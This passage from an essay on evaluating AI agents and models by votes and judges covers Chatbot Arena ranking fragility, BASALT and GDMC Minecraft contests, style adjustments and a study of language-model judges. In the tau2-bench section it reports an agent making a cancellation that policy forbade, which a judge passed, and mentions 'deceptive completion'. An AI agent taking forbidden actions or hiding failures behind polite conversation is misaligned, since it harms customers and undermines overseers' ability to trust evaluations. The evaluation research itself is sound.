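The audit also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. Retiring models can affect the ranking because the prompts change over time. The audit simulated this with four models, gradually changing the type of task and retiring one model halfway through. The final order differed from the order when all four stayed in.

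Arena has since changed several of its practices, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*:

- In July 2025 it began to give less weight to votes on pairs that meet often. This made the intervals wider and produced more ties.
- In September 2025 it started to remove votes from users with very unusual voting patterns, and to mark the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release.
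- In May 2026 it added a correction for voters who favoured the model on the left, after finding this bias in a new type of vote.

Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several versions privately and withdraw them. A company that offers a model on the arena before its general release must now confirm in writing that the arena version and the released version are identical. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

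The policy states that reweighting keeps scores unbiased however often each model appears. Reweighting accounts for uneven schedules, but it can't show how a retired model would do on today's prompts, or remove the luck from a score that a company picked out of 27. The policy also doesn't say whether a model's final score excludes votes from before its release.

All these findings concern honest votes, but close rankings are also vulnerable to people who vote dishonestly to help or harm a model.

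### Rankings that held

Some rankings stay the same under quite different methods. *DashArena* (Wang and Deng, 2026) compared interactive data dashboards built by seven language models and by people. The ranking was stable under the Bradley–Terry model, a similar model based on the bell curve, and a simple average of win rates.

The agreement between the Bradley–Terry order and the order of average win rates is little evidence that the ranking is stable, because the two are almost bound to agree when every pair of entrants meets about equally often. Eight entrants on 120 tasks can form 3,360 matches, and Wang and Deng used 3,325 comparisons, so nearly every pair seems to have met on nearly every task.

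The votes also came from a single language model trained to judge dashboards, so the ranking couldn't reflect disagreement between judges. The model agreed with the majority of three human judges on 79.8% of 99 test pairs. It agreed on 92% of the pairs where the three were unanimous, but on only 66% of those where they were split. A human panel might therefore have ranked closely matched entrants differently.

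Wang and Deng did calculate their confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks, just as an agent contest can resample whole seeds.

### Fifteen entrants and 3,000 votes

An agent contest with 15 entrants has 105 possible pairs. If 3,000 votes are spread evenly, each pair gets about 29, the same as the average on Chatbot Arena, and each entrant gets 400. If the votes are also independent, the leader must be good enough to beat the runner-up about 57% of the time for its lead to be convincing at the 95% level. If the contest divides its votes equally among four tasks, as BASALT roughly did, the leader on a single task needs a win rate of about 63%. Both thresholds are higher when many votes share a video or a judge, because those votes are not independent.

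Fragile top places are therefore at least as likely in such a contest as in an arena. Removing roughly 30 to 45 well-chosen votes, or 1% to 1.5% of the total, would erase a lead that is only just convincing. Organisers can run the removal test quickly, since Huang and colleagues analysed about 50,000 votes in under three minutes on a laptop. But organisers should compare the number of removals needed with the noise in the votes, not with the percentages from arenas.

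It would be more informative to recompute the ranking with one judge, one seed or one entrant removed at a time, since any of these could easily have been different. BASALT's busiest judge cast about a tenth of the votes, and each of the competition's ten seeds probably accounted for a similar share. If removing one judge or seed changes the winner, the organisers should call the result a tie or collect more votes. Leaving out the human players and the random agent would show whether the order of the ordinary agents depends on them.

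A single cycle would be nearly impossible to detect with 29 votes per pair, because a measured win rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Divisions between judges are a more practical concern. A contest has far fewer judges than an arena, so its result depends more on each judge's tastes, but each judge casts enough votes to show a clear preference.

Fixing the entrants and tasks avoids most of the arena's problems with retired models and changing prompts. Selective entry can still matter if teams may submit several agents and keep the best result. Even with one agent per team, the winner's score is likely to be too high. If all 15 agents were equally good, the luckiest would win about 54% of its 400 matches on average.

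## Whether winning votes means meeting the brief

A leaderboard can reward the wrong thing even if its order stays the same when any one judge or seed is left out, because the judges may all share a preference unrelated to the brief. Organisers can test for this by including entrants whose order they already know, comparing overall verdicts with answers to narrower questions, checking whether irrelevant qualities win votes, and looking for measurements that don't depend on the voters.

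### Experts, agents and a random player

In BASALT 2022, the two organisers who played as human experts scored 2.43 and 2.17 overall. The best agent, GoUp, scored 0.73, and the agent that acted at random scored −1.35. On the leaderboard that Milani and colleagues published, both experts beat every agent in all four tasks, and the random agent came last in each.

But these entrants differ so much in skill that a judge who had never read the brief could have ranked them correctly by picking whichever player seemed more competent.

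The three known entrants also make the scores look more reliable than they are, because they account for about 87% of the variance among the 15 overall scores on the leaderboard. If a second panel gave these three the same scores but shuffled the other twelve scores at random, the two panels' scores would still correlate at about 0.92 on average.

Most of the entries are in that uncertain middle. Nine of them, including the organisers' baseline, scored between −0.15 and −0.38. This range is narrower than the gap between the two experts, who presumably both met the brief.

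The tone of the judges' written comments distinguished human experts from programs, but it did not reliably distinguish the best program, GoUp, from the worst, the random agent. Milani and colleagues sorted the comments into positive, neutral and negative. In matches involving a human expert, 92% of comments were positive, compared with 74% for GoUp and 63% for the random agent. The experts' figures differed significantly from every agent's, but the difference between GoUp and the random agent was not significant.

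A harder test would use pairs of recordings that differ in only one requirement. Organisers could take a recording of a good waterfall and make a copy that ends ten seconds early, before the player turns round to take the picture. If judges care about the picture, they should prefer the full recording.

Wu and Aji took a similar approach with text in *Style Over Substance*, where crowd workers, experts and language models compared answers that contained deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Judges with those priorities could still place an expert far above a random text generator.

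### What one verdict hides

An overall rating doesn't show which parts of a task an agent did well. GoUp was rated 1.21 on the waterfall task, compared with 1.94 and 2.42 for the experts. According to Milani and colleagues, it made waterfalls at a rate close to that of the human players, but did much worse on everything else on the judges' form, including the choice of location and the quality of the picture.

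In the cave task, GoUp was reasonably good at searching and at reaching places likely to have caves, but it struggled to find the caves. Milani and colleagues suspect that the fault lies in the part of the program that recognises caves. A developer who saw only the rating of 0.31 might have worked on the agent's walking instead.

A player can win without meeting every requirement. In the house task, the brief asked for a house in the style of the village. One judge voted for a player because it had managed to build a house, while noting that it had used the wrong type of block. The vote was probably right, since an unsuitable house is better than none, but it is weak evidence that the player can build in a given style.

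Answers to the narrower questions can also show where judges ignored the brief when voting. If a judge ticks that only the left player made a waterfall and then votes for the right player, the vote needs explaining. An analyst could count such cases using the published BASALT answers. Milani and colleagues report average answers for each agent, which don't show how often this happened.

Even a high rate of agreement would be only modest evidence, because the same person gives both answers. Someone who likes one video may rate it higher on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. GDMC's marks are compatible with such an effect. Hervé and Salge (2021), in *Comparing PCG metrics with Human Evaluation in Minecraft Settlement Generation*, calculated rank correlations between the judges' four categories for ten of the competing programs. The correlation was 0.88 for narrative and aesthetics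 and 0.76 for functionality and aesthetics, but only 0.37 for narrative and adaptability.

Judges may be more willing to see a story in an attractive settlement (a halo effect), or skilled programmers may write programs that do well on both narrative and aesthetics. Organisers could find out by having different judges mark different categories. If the correlation between the two scores then fell sharply, by more than the extra noise between judges would explain, the halo effect would be the better explanation.

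### Does looking human win votes?

Human-likeness may well have had a halo effect in BASALT, because judges answered a question about it before giving their overall verdict. No brief required human-likeness, but one judge explained a vote in the pen task by saying that the losing player had done nothing "and still behaved like a bot".

The comment doesn't prove that the player lost the vote for looking like a bot, since doing nothing was reason enough to lose it. GoUp's victory also suggests that any penalty for looking like a bot was limited. The team combined trained components with hand-written scripts, which might be expected to look mechanical, and still got the highest rating of any agent in three of the four tasks.

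Human-likeness is different from skill. In their navigation study, Milani and colleagues trained three agents until each took about 12 seconds to reach its goal. Judges could usually tell two of them from human players but not the third, which the researchers had trained to move more smoothly. So a judge who rewards human-likeness may prefer one agent over another that does the task equally well.

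The study included no question about who had done the task better, so it can't show whether smooth movement makes an agent seem more successful. The BASALT votes could provide some evidence if an analyst selected waterfall matches in which the judge ticked the same boxes for both players, then checked whether the more human-like player usually won. Ideally, the human-likeness answers would come from other judges who saw the same videos, because a judge who already prefers one player may call it more human-like for that reason.

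Even then, the smoother player may have chosen a better location. An experiment could control for location by showing some judges a successful episode as the agent played it, and others the same episode with the sudden camera movements smoothed out. If the smoothed version won more often against the same rivals, judges would be rewarding the way the agent moved.

Defining "human-like" would also help. Milani and colleagues acknowledge that BASALT's question has the same ambiguity as the navigation studies, and that it also does not specify whether a human-like agent should resemble a novice or an expert.

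### Length and formatting in the arenas

Language-model arenas have much better evidence on irrelevant qualities, because a program can easily count the words and headings in an answer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the arena's founders added four such features to the Bradley–Terry model: the length of the answer and the numbers of headers, lists and pieces of bold text. The chance that model *i* beats model *j* becomes

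$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=F\Big(u_i-u_j+\sum_s \gamma_s z_s\Big)$$

Here *z*ₛ is the difference between the two answers in feature *s*, divided by their total for that feature and then put on a common scale. Because of the division, a gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The coefficient *γ*ₛ measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning.

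Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the common scale gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, an answer that is one standard deviation longer in relative terms would win about 56% of votes against an equally good rival. That advantage is equivalent to about 43 points on the arena's rating scale, enough to move a model several places when ratings are close.

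The adjustment left the top of the ranking unchanged but moved some other models a long way:

| Model | Unadjusted rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Before the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Afterward they ranked well below it, which fits many users' impression at the time that Claude deserved a higher place.

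Style can be part of quality, so the adjusted ranking is not necessarily the true one. LMSYS notes that people care about how an answer is written as well as its content. Someone comparing five laptops is better served by a table than by a long paragraph, and removing the effect of formatting would also remove the credit a model had earned for providing one.

Length is also hard to separate from substance, because the two often come together. A worked explanation makes an answer to a maths question both longer and better. The model estimates the length coefficient partly from cases where the same system gives a longer answer to one question than to another. If the longer answers win because they contain more useful steps, the coefficient rises, and systems that usually explain their reasoning lose rating points for doing so. LMSYS acknowledges this and says it would like to run randomised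 trials.

Such trials would be much easier to run for formatting than for length. Researchers can remove the bolding from an answer without changing a word, then show the two versions to different voters, but to halve the answer's length they would have to decide which content to drop.

Arenas have since adjusted for more features. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emojis and emotional tone, though Arena warns that a positive tone may also go with better answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival arena that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. Adjusting for loading time seems easier to justify, at least for a ranking of answers, because a delay doesn't change the text.

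One adjustment may not suit every kind of question. In August 2025, Arena went back to unadjusted ratings for its search leaderboard after noticing that style had different effects there. In May 2026, it studied a new kind of comparison that interrupts an existing conversation, and found that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Perhaps users had grown used to that company's style, or its models may have continued their own kind of reply more naturally. Arena now adjusts for this too.

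Organisers with a written brief have an advantage over an arena because they can use the brief to decide which features are irrelevant. In BASALT's waterfall task, the beauty of the picture is plainly relevant, but the sharpness of the video file is not. Equalising irrelevant features before judging, for instance by recording every agent at the same resolution, is better than correcting for them afterwards. Where the brief doesn't settle whether a feature is relevant, organisers can publish the ranking with and without an adjustment for it, as LMSYS did.

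### Checking settlements by program

Hervé and Salge ran ten programs from the 2018 to 2020 GDMC contests at the same 20 places on a Minecraft map, although two of the programs kept crashing and completed only 12 and 6 runs. They measured each settlement in about a dozen ways, averaged the results for each program and compared those averages with the program's average marks from the judges.

Functionality marks gave the clearest results. They had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the share of blocks that a player can use, such as beds and chests, and 0.81 with the share that provide food. Narrative marks had a correlation of 0.81 with the number of different block types. This suggests that judges noticed some of what they were supposed to, even in large settlements that they had limited time to explore.

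No measure of aesthetics or adaptability reached the researchers' threshold for significance. A count of decorative blocks, such as coloured wool and glass, correlated at 0.32 with the aesthetics marks. A measure of how well a settlement used local materials, which the judges' guidelines mention under adaptability, correlated at 0.42 with the adaptability marks. Either the judges overlooked the materials or they based their marks on something else, such as how well the houses followed the slope.

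All this evidence is thin. With only ten programs, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.85 runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.96. Hervé and Salge checked about 70 correlations, and five passed their threshold when chance alone would produce fewer than one. But the five overlap, because programs that place many useful blocks also tend to provide food, and functionality is part of the overall mark. The settlements the judges saw were also on different maps from the ones the researchers measured.

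Even a strong correlation wouldn't justify replacing the judges with the functional score, since a competitor could easily raise that score by scattering beds across a field. The score may also be a poor measure of what the judges were asked to assess, so a weak correlation wouldn't show that they were wrong. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that preferences from language-model judges did not correlate with more concrete measures. This is a stronger reason for doubt because those measures were closer to what the judges were meant to reward.

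Measures of agents' work can also have hidden faults. Arena's leaderboard for agents, launched in June 2026, relies on signals from real sessions, such as file downloads, complaints and repeated attempts, while its other leaderboards use pairwise votes. One signal measured how quickly an agent recovered after a failed command. It used only sessions in which something had gone wrong, so an agent that never made a mistake got no credit. When Arena revised the signal in October 2026 to count failures per command, many models changed position.

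### What a log or video doesn't show

Customer-service agents make a good test case because researchers can inspect the database after each conversation. Im's study of such agents also compared several automatic evaluators on all 2,160 of its episodes, which came from the tau2-bench benchmark. The benchmark's own scoring checks the final database and the agent's required actions against a prepared answer. A language-model judge reads the conversation and the log of the agent's actions. A much simpler rule checks only whether the task called for a change to the data and whether the agent made one.

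The language model GPT-4.1 mini gave the same verdict on 98.2% of episodes when it judged them twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed. In one of them, the agent cancelled a reservation at the customer's request, although the airline's policy did not allow it. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the episode.

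Im then compared the evaluators with the final human labels for the 120 episodes that two people had read and discussed. The table shows the results when the language models received the full conversations. The agreement figures are estimates for all 2,160 episodes, and the other columns are counts.

| Evaluator | Agreement with people on whether the agent handled the request correctly | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct episodes failed, of 55 |
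|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 62% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 62% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 58% | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 77% | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 82% | 0 | 9 |

The simple rule caught every forbidden change, and no language model agreed with people significantly more often than it did. But the rule can't distinguish right changes from wrong ones, so it missed 25 episodes in which the agent should have changed something but made the wrong change or made it at the wrong time. The benchmark's scoring did best overall, though it failed nine episodes that people considered fully correct. The models OpenAI has released since GPT-5.6 Sol may be better judges.

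Policy compliance was harder for every evaluator to judge. In the main comparison, none agreed with the human labels more often than a rule that always answered "compliant", which matched those labels in 69% of cases. An organiser who reported 67% agreement without this baseline could make a useless evaluator look reliable.

People judging quickly could make the same mistake as the language models, because a polite conversation gives little sign that anything is wrong. The log shows the forbidden change, but the reader has to recognise that it broke the policy. A person who sees only the final message has even less evidence. In October 2026, Arena introduced an index for failures such as unauthorised actions and "deceptive completion", which users may not notice when they vote.

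A judge watching a Minecraft video sees only what is in front of the agent, so a fence may have a gap that the camera never shows, or a cow may wander out after the agent turns away. The brief for the house task reduces this problem by requiring a slow turn at the end, but that doesn't reveal damage elsewhere in the village. Organisers could record the positions of blocks and animals during each episode, without giving the agent this information, and use it to check what the judges reported.

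A video also can't show how a team made its agent. BASALT's organisers wanted to encourage methods that learn from human feedback, and in 2022 they asked five advisers to choose teams for separate research prizes. Three of the five choices went to KAIROS and KABasalt, which both scored below the organisers' baseline in the votes. Both results can be right, because the brief described a Minecraft task and the advisers judged research.

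### How detailed a rubric should be

A rubric is a list of criteria with instructions for scoring each one. It can stop judges from forgetting a requirement, and it makes them more likely to treat similar episodes alike. For open-ended tasks, though, every added rule fixes in advance a decision that a judge might have made better after seeing the episode.

BASALT's form for the animal pen task has six yes-or-no questions for each player, so it is already close to a rubric. Organisers could give one point per question.

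| Requirement | Neat but empty pen | Two cows in a pen far from the houses, after trampling a farm | Player that does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm to the village | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Enclosed space | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two animals of one species | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No other species | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Beside a house | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 1 |

An empty pen scores nothing for keeping other species out, because judges must answer "no" on the form when there are no animals inside. The first two players therefore tie, although one has no animals in the pen and the other has ruined somebody's crops. Judges would agree on the points quite easily, but the players tie because each requirement has the same weight. Different weights would produce a winner, and those weights would become part of the brief even if the organisers hadn't thought about them carefully.

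Nobody seems to have run a direct experiment in which some people judge agents' episodes with a detailed rubric and others with only the brief. The closest recent evidence is Im's study, in which narrowing the policy question to the final outcome raised the two readers' raw agreement but not their kappa. The narrower question also changed what was being measured, because violations that the agent later repaired no longer counted. Excluding them is reasonable if only the outcome matters, but not if the company wants to know how often its agents break the rules.

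The policy document gave Im's language-model judges a more detailed standard, but it made little difference to the two weaker models. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught all the forbidden changes, but it also rejected 40 of the 55 fully correct episodes, compared with 11 without the policy. The extra detail made this judge stricter without making it better at telling good work from bad. Human judges may respond differently, but organisers should test a rubric on good episodes as well as bad ones before adopting it.

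For a task like the waterfall, a short rubric could cover whether the agent made a waterfall and whether it appears in the final view. Judges should still compare beauty without set criteria. If organisers also gave points for height, the amount of visible sky and the waterfall's position in the picture, judges would probably agree more, but they would be measuring the inputs to a reward function instead of judging beauty.

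It is safer to record separately whether each agent met the definite requirements, and let judges weigh those requirements in an overall verdict. Organisers can then state a few consequences explicitly, such as whether an agent that harms the village can still win, and publish beside each agent's rating how often it met each requirement. If judges keep voting for agents that break a rule, organisers should read the judges' justifications before tightening the rubric. Some judges may have missed the violation, while others may have noticed it and reasonably decided that the other agent was worse.
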